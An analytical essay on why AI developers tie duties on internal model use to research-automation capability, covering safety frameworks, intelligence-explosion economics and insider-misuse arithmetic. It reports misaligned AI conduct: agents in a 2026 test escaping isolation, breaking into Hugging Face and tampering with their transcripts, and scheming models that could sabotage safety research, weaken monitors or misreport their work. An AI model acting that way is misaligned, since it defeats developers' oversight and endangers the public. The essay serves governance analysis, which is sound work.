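# Why AI developers tie duties on internal model use to research-automation capability

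## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and internal deployment

AI developers use their own models internally, often before outsiders can, to write code, search documents and run experiments. A few developers have published rules that limit this internal use. At Google DeepMind, the clearest case, the limits apply mainly once a model can greatly speed up AI research or do it without people. A model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would mostly trigger other rules, which cover release to outsiders. Why would limits on internal use depend on whether a model can do AI research rather than whether it can help make a weapon?

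Developers tie duties on internal use to research-automation capability largely because a model with that capability can cause harm before it is released. AI research happens on the developer's own computers, where the model could do the work badly or sabotage it. By contrast, developers mostly expect outsiders to make weapons with a model, after the company releases it.

### What a safety framework is

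A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Two of the best known are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The idea came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write frameworks, and four more joined later.

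Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025, when METR updated its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The survey found nine recurring elements, and six of the twelve policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contain all nine.

| Element | What it covers | Frameworks with it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
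| Weight security | Keeping the model itself out of unauthorised hands | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | Preventing unauthorised use of dangerous capabilities | 12 |
| Halting deployment | When the developer will stop deploying a model | 9 |
| Halting development | When the developer will stop building it | 8 |
| Full elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Evaluation timing | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
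| Accountability | Oversight from inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updates | How the policy changes over time | 12 |

Staff use is not one of the nine elements. The closest element is deployment safeguards, which all twelve companies have, but METR describes these as measures against unauthorised use, which fits a malicious customer much better than an employee doing ordinary work. The counts are also a little old. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and had reached version 3.3 by the end of May, and Google DeepMind published a new version in April.

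Anthropic (2026) still described its policy as voluntary when it announced the February rewrite, but the law has begun to make such policies binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, describe in it how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and comply with what they wrote. OpenAI now addresses legal requirements of this kind in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and uses the older one to set out its own approach, including where its practice goes further than the law.

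Even so, a "duty" in this field is usually a company's promise, and the company sets its own thresholds and mostly checks its own compliance. GovAI noted that Anthropic's new reporting depends largely on the company's own account, and a commentary on Google DeepMind's April update, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticized the company for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

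### From threat model to duty

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability that triggers duties when a model reaches it. Developers build each threshold through a fixed sequence of steps, which explains much of why different thresholds bring different duties.

A capability threshold starts from a threat model, which describes a plausible way an AI model could lead to a catastrophe. For example, someone with basic laboratory training might want to release a pathogen but lack the expertise, which a chatbot could supply. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and defines the minimum capability a model would need for each. That minimum becomes the threshold, and the company calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the pathogen example, the threshold would be something like the ability to help people with modest resources enough to make serious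 attacks more likely than they were without AI.

The developer then has to find out whether a given model has reached the capability threshold. Developers test for this with evaluations, which can easily underestimate a model because models often do better with good tools and more computing time than in a bare test. Google DeepMind therefore tries to give its models that kind of help during testing. It also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model can reach the capability threshold between one full assessment and the next. If a model has reached the capability threshold, the duties on internal use apply.

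OpenAI went through these steps in public in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Its framework has two levels, High for capabilities that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for those that could create a new kind of danger. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after expert assessments and a few days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It gathered more evidence and concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that the model had reached that level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The finding meant that OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards. For more than three weeks before that, OpenAI had a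 model that might or might not have reached the Critical level, and such uncertainty is fairly common with thresholds of this kind.

METR found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A misuse threshold covers help that a model could give a harmful user, such as a weapon-maker or a hacker, and a research-automation threshold covers a model's ability to speed up or automate AI research. Based on a count from the survey's table, only six of the twelve companies list AI research among the threats they cover, including Microsoft, which files it under "advanced autonomy". The other six seem to have no research-automation threshold that a rule about staff use could depend on.

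### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse occurs when a person uses a model to cause harm. A misaligned model pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend, and its user may be innocent. For example, an engineer might ask a model to clean up monitoring software, and the model might leave a gap that lets its own later actions go undetected.

The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters for staff use because developers check employees' backgrounds and restrict their access. A developer may therefore decide that it already controls insider misuse, meaning harmful use by someone with authorised access. These measures do not address the model's own behaviour. If the worry is misalignment, a trustworthy engineer with broad access to important systems may even be a more dangerous user than one with less access, because the model works with the engineer's access too.

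Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that, for the main kinds of misalignment it considered, catastrophic harm is more likely to come from use inside the company than from use by customers. This is the developer's judgment of its own models and concerns only misalignment, but it suggests that considering only release to customers would miss the larger part of that risk.

Research automation does not belong wholly to either kind. Google DeepMind treats it as making several dangers worse at once: a misaligned model would have more important work to interfere with, someone who stole the model could use it to build stronger ones, and society could find it harder to manage AI risks.

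### Development, staff use and release

Frameworks attach duties to stages in a model's life as well as to its abilities. *Further development* means continued training and testing, such as training a model overnight and then giving it programming puzzles in a sealed-off computing environment to see whether it has improved. *Internal deployment* means using the model for practical work inside the company, such as having it find out why a program keeps crashing and edit the code. *External deployment* means making the model available to people or organisations outside the company, such as a bookkeeper at another firm who pays to have it sort invoices.

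A model's answers to training puzzles stay in an isolated environment, if the isolation holds. A code edit goes into a system that other people depend on. A bookkeeper who uses the model for invoices is one of perhaps millions of users the developer doesn't know, some of whom will want to do harm. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies on different protections at different stages for this reason. During training, it cannot yet be sure how a model will behave, so it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, the company relies more on the model's own alignment and the controls built around it. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

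Whether a duty applies can therefore depend on what an activity is called. If a company promises safeguards before release, the promise doesn't cover a model that its staff use for six months and that never goes on sale. Timing can also leave internal use uncovered. Google DeepMind schedules its full capability assessment of a new model before the first external deployment, which can come well after employees have started using it.

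The boundary of internal deployment is also unclear. OpenAI includes the use of models in isolated environments in its research stage, so a model that spends a week designing and running training experiments inside a sealed computing cluster could count as research, even though it is doing useful work for the company, as an internally deployed model would. Google DeepMind's duty applies to "high-risk" internal deployment, so the company must first judge which staff uses qualify.

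The earliest stage can also be dangerous. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, and it now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, cites the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment at every stage of training. The company has also begun rewriting its framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It was still using the existing ratings in November, when it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity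 rating*.

### What a threshold can require

Some duties protect the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove its safeguards. A thief can do this whether or not the model is on sale, so the duty makes sense as soon as the weights exist, and Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for both misuse and research-automation thresholds. This qualifies the pattern, because a model that could help with weapons does create a duty inside the company to secure its weights, though it may not bring any extra restriction on how employees use it.

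Misuse and misalignment differ most visibly in the safeguards they call for on a model's use. A developer can guard against misuse by training the model to refuse, verifying users' identities and closing suspicious accounts. Anthropic's plans from October 2024, which it keeps on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), had four layers: access controls, instant filtering of requests and answers, slower analysis afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its refusals). All four are meant to catch a bad user. For research automation, Google DeepMind lists limits on what the model can access, monitoring with a way to raise alarms, audits and alignment training, in addition to measures against large-scale misuse. Here the developer is mostly watching the model, and it has as much reason to do that when the model is used internally as when it is used elsewhere.

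A threshold can also require the developer to explain in writing why it considers a particular use acceptable. The document must address residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Its most demanding form is the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats that standard as a goal and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those industries will be hard when each new level of capability brings surprises. Anthropic's policy used a related document, the affirmative case, which identifies a model's main misalignment risks and shows how the company has mitigated them. The value of a written argument depends on the people who are free to reject it, and at Google DeepMind those people sit on the company's own governance bodies.

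METR found conditions for stopping deployment in nine safety frameworks and for stopping development in eight. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anthropic revised its policy in April 2026 partly to make clear that it remains free to pause when the policy does not require it.

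### Where the pattern holds

At Google DeepMind, reaching a research-automation threshold triggers a review of high-risk internal use, but reaching a misuse threshold does not. A lower level, for models that might evade oversight, also covers such use. Anthropic partly follows this pattern. Its earlier policy required an affirmative case once a model crossed the research-automation threshold, but the company volunteered reports on sabotage risk for models it judged to be below that threshold. At the High level, OpenAI's 2025 framework instead ties safeguards for internal deployment to cyber capability, not self-improvement. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted this oddity when the framework was published.

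## How automated AI research could cause harm before any release

A model that can automate research could cause harm inside the company that built it in two ways. It might speed up research so much that new capabilities arrive before anyone has tested for them. Or, if it is misaligned, it might damage the company's safety research, its safeguards or the next models the company trains. The two dangers can combine, but they depend on different assumptions, so one could be plausible without the other.

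### Progress that outruns the tests

Suppose a developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities every six months, and then AI starts to do so much of the research that progress becomes five times as fast. The company would now make 30 months of progress, at the old rate, between tests. To limit that to six months' worth, it would have to test about every five weeks.

In 2023, AI systems could only complete research tasks that take a person seconds, but by September 2026 the best systems could complete tasks that take experts hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

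The route from faster research to harm has four steps, and each needs an assumption.

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI takes over much of a developer's research | AI can do most kinds of research task, and the company lets it |
| Research speeds up | A shortage of researchers is what mostly holds progress back, rather than a shortage of computing power, data or time |
| New capabilities arrive between tests | The company doesn't speed up its testing and decisions to match |
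| An untested capability leads to harm | The harm can happen while the model is still inside the company |

A developer can help its tests keep up by running them whenever a model has gained a certain amount of ability, instead of on fixed dates. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds serve roughly that purpose. AI could also run many of the tests. But the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that AI may speed up capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation at the company and society's ability to respond. Deliberation is probably hard to speed up. OpenAI needed more than three weeks to reach its verdict on Astra. If research moved at five times the old pace, a company that took that long would make what used to be about four months of progress before it decided.

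### When progress feeds on itself

The example keeps the speed-up constant at five, but it could also grow, which would be more alarming. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine much smarter than people could design even better machines, and he called the result an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argued that AI able to automate all of AI development could set off such an explosion through better software, without more computer chips. New chips take years to make and involve many outside firms, whereas a developer can use improved software for further research almost immediately.

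Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends largely on r, the number of doublings of software capability that each doubling of research effort yields. Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, or better ones. Progress therefore speeds up if r is greater than 1 and slows down if r is less than 1. If r is 1.5, one doubling of effort gives 1.5 doublings of software, which act as another 1.5 doublings of effort and give 2.25 doublings of software, and so on. If r is 0.5, one doubling of effort gives half a doubling of software, then a quarter, and so on.

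Chan and colleagues derive the condition from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here A is software quality and E is research labour. The exponent λ measures how much additional labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, labour is proportional to software quality, so E = kA. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, which rises with A as long as λ is bigger than β. The number r is λ/β.

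Estimates of r are uncertain. Chan and colleagues rely on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1, so progress could well fade. If we take the averages at face value, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first would take around 4.5 months, which is roughly the current pace, and nine doublings would take about 17 months. By then, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

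Testing every six months works poorly when progress accelerates like that. The same figures work out to about one and a half doublings in the first six months, a little over two in the next six, and more than five in the five months after that. A company might see no sign of trouble in two rounds of tests and then run the third far too late.

Chan and colleagues give several good reasons to distrust the curve. Extended far enough, it implies infinite progress in a finite time, which is impossible. The historical data also come from years when companies were using more and more computing power, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to research may have come from bigger computers, in which case the true r is lower. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who published papers, which could make their estimate too high or too low. But most estimates leave out the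 improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

### Chips and waiting time

A large AI developer could run millions of AI systems as researchers, but they would need computing power to test their ideas. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses roughly half a million tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way and assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's do. If all these researchers need the same limited set of chips for their experiments, most of them may spend their time waiting.

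How much the shortage of chips matters depends on how large experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what works at full scale from small trials, the available chips can support many experiments. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Forethought replied that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could keep doing so. Chan and colleagues point out that, in the analysis they cite, better algorithms help experiments and training runs in the same proportion, so better algorithms alone don't remove the shortage. Chan and colleagues regard the question as open.

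Time may be harder to save than chips. Frontier training runs can take three months or more. If every new generation of model needed such a run, at most two generations would fit between six-monthly tests, no matter how many researchers the company had. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this "generation time", the time each loop takes, as a neglected factor. Ord shows that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, but it's unclear how far they can take this.

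The fivefold example doesn't depend on runaway growth, however. If AI gave a company 30 months of progress in six months and the gains then stopped, the company would still have a model far beyond anything it had tested. Limits on chips and time are therefore stronger evidence against runaway growth than against a single bad surprise.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI development as a diagram, with arrows between researchers, chips, algorithms and model capabilities. Each arrow has a strength, which is the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by one percent. Multiplying the strengths of the arrows around a loop gives the strength of that loop. If the strengths of the loops that lead from better algorithms back to faster improvement add up to more than 1, progress accelerates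 even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips, which the paper calls self-sustaining acceleration.

To find out whether AI development has reached that point, they multiply three quantities:

- *The return to research*, or how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. They put this at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- *The effect of algorithms on capability*, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate this at about 6.5.
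- *The effect of capability on research*, or how much more research a company gets done for each point that its model gains on the index. They have almost no direct evidence for this.

The product is greater than 1 if the effect of capability on research is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive. As a rough check, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% per point, which is below the 15% needed, and the economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

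The newest models may be closer to the threshold than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, so the newest models could be well above it. The 15% threshold could also be wrong. It is based on a 2024 estimate, for the initial stage of training only, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The economists' list of evidence includes a 2026 estimate of ten times a year for all stages together. Using that estimate in the formula and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. Research effort has probably also grown faster lately than assumed in the calculation, because companies are giving much more computing power to AI coding, which would push the threshold back up.

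So the result could easily shift in either direction. Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, called the calculation very loose in a note that METR (2026) published in July, after an earlier version of the paper had appeared. They wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

A better reason for doubt is that AI may help with some parts of research much more than others. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps you pick apples but may reach only the low branches. The effect on overall progress can then be small. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would still need half as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double.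 Cunningham and colleagues expect limited spurts of progress like this, and think that AI may improve quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at everything else. A company's models might then become far better at optimising training code while learning little about pathogens. They might well also improve at finding security flaws in software, since that is close to programming.

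Chan and colleagues cite the economists' work and rely on much the same evidence, but they are more worried. They agree that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but judge that newer systems are likely approaching it and expect the gap to keep narrowing. They think AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They differ from the economists mainly on how urgently to prepare. If progress did take off, there would be little time to write rules afterwards, so they want governments to consider independent tests before internal deployment and limits on how far capabilities can increase in a given period. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes other observers who expect less dramatic change and compare AI tools in research to the move from paper to digital spreadsheets.

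### A misaligned model doing research work

The second danger is that a misaligned model could damage research, even if research moves no faster than it does today. One such model working on one important project might be enough.

The risk begins when a developer gives a model research work and the access that work requires. This is dangerous only if staff let the model make changes itself instead of just suggesting them. That is already normal at Anthropic, which reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026.

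The model must also be misaligned in a way that affects its work. The most frightening case is scheming, in which the model covertly and strategically pursues aims its developer did not intend. Much milder misalignment could also do harm. Chan and colleagues note that today's systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. A model that fakes a good result, perhaps because its training rewarded good results, can spoil a safety study without any long-term plan.

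For harm to follow, people and monitoring systems must also miss the problem, which is more likely when there is so much work to check. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a position paper, estimates how much research output humans would have to supervise. As a rough illustration, if a company had 2,000 human researchers and AI that did the work of two million, each person would have to check the work of a thousand researchers. Other AI systems could do much of the checking, but Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. They also worry that people who do less of the research will lose the expertise they need to spot mistakes.

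Finally, the damage has to last. If the model distorts safety research, the company may trust a technique that doesn't work. If it weakens a safeguard, later misbehaviour may go unnoticed, including by other models. If it interferes with the training of a successor, the successor may have the same problem along with greater abilities. A company that repeats its most important experiments with separate staff and tools would probably catch some of this, so the damage is less likely to last at a careful company than at a rushed one.

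All four conditions have to hold, so the whole sequence is less likely than any one of them. However, the conditions will tend to become true together. A more capable model is more useful, so it usually gets more access, and it is also better at hiding what it does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

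The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports part of this argument. As Chan and colleagues recount, OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents cyber tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. So large numbers of models can act outside their instructions and interfere with the records people would use to catch them. But the agents were taking a test, and the incident doesn't show that models would sabotage research.

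### Loss of control and hidden power

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, sets out two scenarios for internal deployment. It first describes how a model used inside a company may differ from the one customers get. Staff may use versions that never refuse a request, which developers don't offer to the public. An internal model may also have permission to read and change the company's code, or even the systems that oversee it and the training of its successors. And the company has less reason to invest in safety, since it won't lose customers over a model they never see. Stix and colleagues admit that much of this is speculative, because companies reveal so little about how they use models internally.

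In their first scenario, loss of control, a company unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate its research, perhaps even in place of its safety researchers. Beyond the general worry about misaligned research work, the model can use its position to gather resources such as computing power and access to other systems. Research is good cover for this because it legitimately needs plenty of both.

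In the second scenario, the company's models could be working as intended, and the danger comes from the people who direct them. Automated research sets off an intelligence explosion inside the company, giving it an enormous lead that nobody outside knows about. Its power grows unchecked, and democratic institutions break down, either gradually or abruptly. Few safety frameworks cover the risk that insiders seize power.

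The hidden-power scenario requires more assumptions than the loss-of-control scenario. Progress has to accelerate sharply, so anything that might weaken the feedback loop makes the scenario less likely. The company must also want to keep its best models to itself. Stix and colleagues argue that it might, because the first company to build AI as capable as people could win almost everything, and selling access to its models would help competitors catch up. Their evidence is thin. They mention that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, but that doesn't show that a company would keep a model secret permanently.

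The lead must also turn into real power. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* gives some reason to think it would, arguing that an explosion driven by software alone would strongly concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. An explosion that also required better chips and more factories would spread power more widely. Chan and colleagues share the concern, since checks on power only work while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. But they also say the lead might matter less than it seems, because even very capable AI may have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains, and other companies may catch up.

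### Which steps need an outside user?

AI can take over research, speed it up and gain capabilities that no one has tested, all before a model is released. The step from untested capability to harm is weaker, because a capability only does harm if someone or something uses it. If a model became good enough to help with biological weapons without anyone noticing, but no outsider could use it and the company tested it properly before release, the test would still come in time, even after 30 months' worth of progress. For harm to happen earlier, an employee would have to misuse the model, a thief copy its weights, or the model act on its own. Fast progress makes all of these more dangerous but doesn't cause any of them.

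Outsiders would also cause much of the harm that Chan and colleagues expect from rapid progress. They point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. An attacker would still need to get hold of a capable model, but the speed-up takes away the time society could have used to prepare, long before any release.

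A misaligned model can do harmful research inside a company without involving any outside user. The public might only feel the effects later, when the company releases a successor with faulty safeguards. A test before release may not catch the fault, because the misaligned model could have helped to write the test or train the model being tested. A company can wait until just before release to check a model for weapons knowledge, but if it waits that long to check its automated researchers, it has to rely on work they have already done.

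AI companies also depend on outsiders for money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes an economic loop alongside the technological one, in which higher output funds further research. At a single company, better models bring in revenue, which the company can spend on more chips. A company that keeps its best model to itself gives up that model's revenue and has to rely on its other products or on investors. According to Cunningham and colleagues, investors already provide most of what AI companies spend, so losing that revenue would hardly stop a six-month burst of secret progress, though it might well stop one that lasted for years.

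A research-automation threshold also fits the danger from speed better than the danger from sabotage. The argument from speed depends on how much faster research becomes, which is close to what such a threshold measures. The risk of sabotage depends on what the model can access and whether anyone checks its work, so a model that did only a tenth of a company's research could do serious damage if that tenth included the monitoring software.

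## Why biological and cyber misuse thresholds were tied to release

Developers built their biological and cyber thresholds around the risk of people misusing a model. A model that can explain how to make a virus more dangerous causes harm only if someone uses it for that purpose. Release makes this much more likely because it can increase the number of users from a few thousand employees to hundreds of millions of people outside the company. Developers therefore apply their safeguards against misuse at release. A malicious person could also get the model by stealing its weights, which developers address through security measures.

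The definition of misuse suggests a link to release. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defined it as the risk of "threat actors" using the critical capabilities of "deployed or exfiltrated models" (exfiltrated means stolen). An employee who misuses an unreleased model without copying it fits that definition only if "deployed" includes use by staff.

### Google DeepMind's exemption

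Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind must judge that safeguards on a model's use have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level once the model reaches a misuse threshold. This requirement applies "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For research-automation thresholds, the equivalent requirement covers external deployment and high-risk internal deployment. The previous version, from September 2025, exempted only "further development" from the misuse requirement and didn't mention internal deployment there, which left it unclear whether the requirement applied to internal deployment.

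The company explains in a footnote that it treats the two kinds of threshold differently because of "differences in which deployment could lead to severe harm". In other words, the company thinks that staff use of an automated researcher could lead to severe harm, and that staff use of a model with weapons knowledge could not, or at least not often enough to need its own review. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) had made the point about automated researchers in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, when the company extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of advanced research models, but they didn't discuss staff use of models with weapons knowledge.

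Employees could misuse a model before its release, but Google DeepMind currently judges that the risks of insider misuse at its misuse thresholds are "effectively addressed by our baseline controls", such as background checks and access restrictions. It requires no further measures "at this stage", though it will keep watching for future insider risks.

The same update raised the security that the company recommends for the weights of such models, partly to protect them from insiders. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed this because people increasingly recognise insider threats as a serious risk for AI companies. The change is compatible with the exemption, because weight security is meant to stop an employee from leaving with a copy of the model, whereas the exemption concerns employees' permitted use of it. It's a little odd, though, that background checks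 appear among both the baseline controls and the examples of added security, which makes it unclear how much protection the baseline gave before the update.

### Counting harmful users

The argument is easiest to judge with numbers. The ones below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

Suppose one user in a million would seriously try to cause mass harm with a model. There would be about 100 such people among 100 million outside users. Among 5,000 staff, the chance of even one would be about 1 in 200, or lower if background checks had already kept some bad candidates out. A safeguard that stops half the harmful outsiders would stop 50 people, while a perfect safeguard on staff would stop 0.005 on average, at most. On these figures, it makes sense to start with outside users.

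More generally, the risk from a group of users is roughly

$$H = N \times p \times s$$

where N is the number of users, p is the share who want to cause harm, and s is how likely each of those is to succeed, compared with an outsider who faces no safeguards. Release raises N by a factor of 20,000 in the example. For staff to be as dangerous as the public, their p and s together would have to be 20,000 times as high. That sounds like a lot, but there are reasons to think that both are higher for staff.

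Staff may be able to use versions of a model that don't refuse requests. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to what companies should tell regulators, calls these versions "helpful-only". Anthropic had such versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and used one in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols. Some people have to use helpful-only versions because testing a model that refuses to answer would underestimate its abilities. Suppose the risk without safeguards is 100 from outsiders and 0.005 from staff. If the public version's safeguards stop 99 of every 100 harmful outsiders and staff face no safeguards, the risk from outsiders falls to 1 and the risk from staff stays at 0.005.

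Staff may also have more computing power and more skill with the model than customers do. If that makes a harmful employee ten times as likely to succeed, the figure for staff rises to 0.05.

Finally, the rate of one in a million applies to people picked at random from the public, but a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group looks for someone with access and can offer them money or threaten them. If it recruited just one of the 5,000 employees, there would be one harmful employee instead of the expected 0.005.

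| Assumption, added to those above it | Risk from outsiders | Risk from staff | Outsiders compared with staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful user per million | 100 | 0.005 | 20,000 times |
| Safeguards stop 99% of harmful outsiders and no staff | 1 | 0.005 | 200 times |
| A harmful employee is ten times as likely to succeed | 1 | 0.05 | 20 times |
| An outside group recruits one employee | 1 | 10 | One tenth |

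Unfiltered models and extra computing power narrow the gap from 20,000 to 20, but staff are still the smaller risk. They become the larger risk only when an organisation sets out to recruit a malicious employee, so the argument from the number of users is weak in that case but holds up well for an employee acting alone.

Such an organisation would often do better to steal the weights and run the model itself for as long as it liked than to have its recruit use the model at work. Weight security is the right defence against theft, as developers claim. But the better that security gets, the more attractive it becomes to have the recruit ask the questions at work and take home only the answers.

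The second line of the table also implies that good safeguards at release make staff a larger share of the remaining risk. If the safeguards stopped 99.99% of harmful outsiders, the risk from outsiders would be 0.01, only twice the original figure for staff. An exemption that made sense when public safeguards were poor may need to be reconsidered once they are excellent.

### Few users or trusted users?

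If the argument rested only on the number of people with access, a small release to outsiders should also bring light duties. Google DeepMind partly agrees. It considers the scope of a deployment when it assesses risk, reasoning that small, private deployments may be much less dangerous than public ones. It may also skip its full capability assessment before giving a model to a few trusted testers.

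Before a small release, however, the responsible governance body has to find the residual risk acceptable, with a safety case if the model has reached a Critical Capability Level. A misuse threshold requires no such finding before employees use the same model. The size of the group can't explain this exemption, because a release to 20 outside testers would need approval and internal use by 5,000 employees would not. The exemption has to depend on trust in the staff, and on the background checks and access restrictions that are supposed to justify that trust.

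Other industries don't seem to rely on trust alone. Stix and colleagues found that limits on internal access and use recur across safety-critical sectors outside AI. Google DeepMind also restricts access, but its framework doesn't specify how many people can still use a model that has reached a misuse threshold, or whether the restrictions are stricter for a version without refusals. The exemption for internal use is much easier to defend if 50 people have access than if 5,000 do.

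### Biology: a strong case with one expensive exception

The argument is strongest for biological weapons. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. An employee planning such an attack would still need materials, a place to work and considerable practical laboratory skill, none of which an AI company's offices supply. Extra computing power might help with designing a pathogen, but it does little to help grow one. The tenfold advantage in the table is therefore probably too high for biological weapons.

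Outside groups are also less likely to recruit an insider. A state that wanted a biological weapon could employ its own biologists, and would probably have better uses for a spy inside an AI company. A terrorist group has more to gain from a model's advice but is less able to find and recruit an employee. The remaining threat is mostly from lone insiders who want to kill many people, and they are very rare.

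Even one harmful employee could do a great deal of damage. Google DeepMind itself recommends protecting the weights of such models because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. In the invented example, the chance of having one harmful person on the staff was 1 in 200. A company might reasonably rely on ordinary background checks to manage that risk if an attack would kill a few people. That seems less reasonable if the attack could cause an epidemic, even after allowing for the many ways the attacker could fail in the laboratory.

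Access restrictions also have to work the first time. If an employee gets usable instructions out of an unfiltered model, the employee still has them after the company closes the account. Theft of the weights is worse, because the thief could keep asking questions for years, but a single long conversation might be enough for one attack.

### Cyber: a weaker case

An employee could plan, test and carry out a cyberattack from a desk, without a laboratory. Computing power would help at every stage, since it lets the model examine more software for flaws. Outside organisations also have more reason to recruit an employee for cyber misuse. Google DeepMind notes that well-resourced states might be interested in models that greatly assist cyberattacks, and these states are the organisations best able to recruit an engineer. Both p and s are therefore likely to be higher for cyber misuse than for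 biological misuse, perhaps by a lot.

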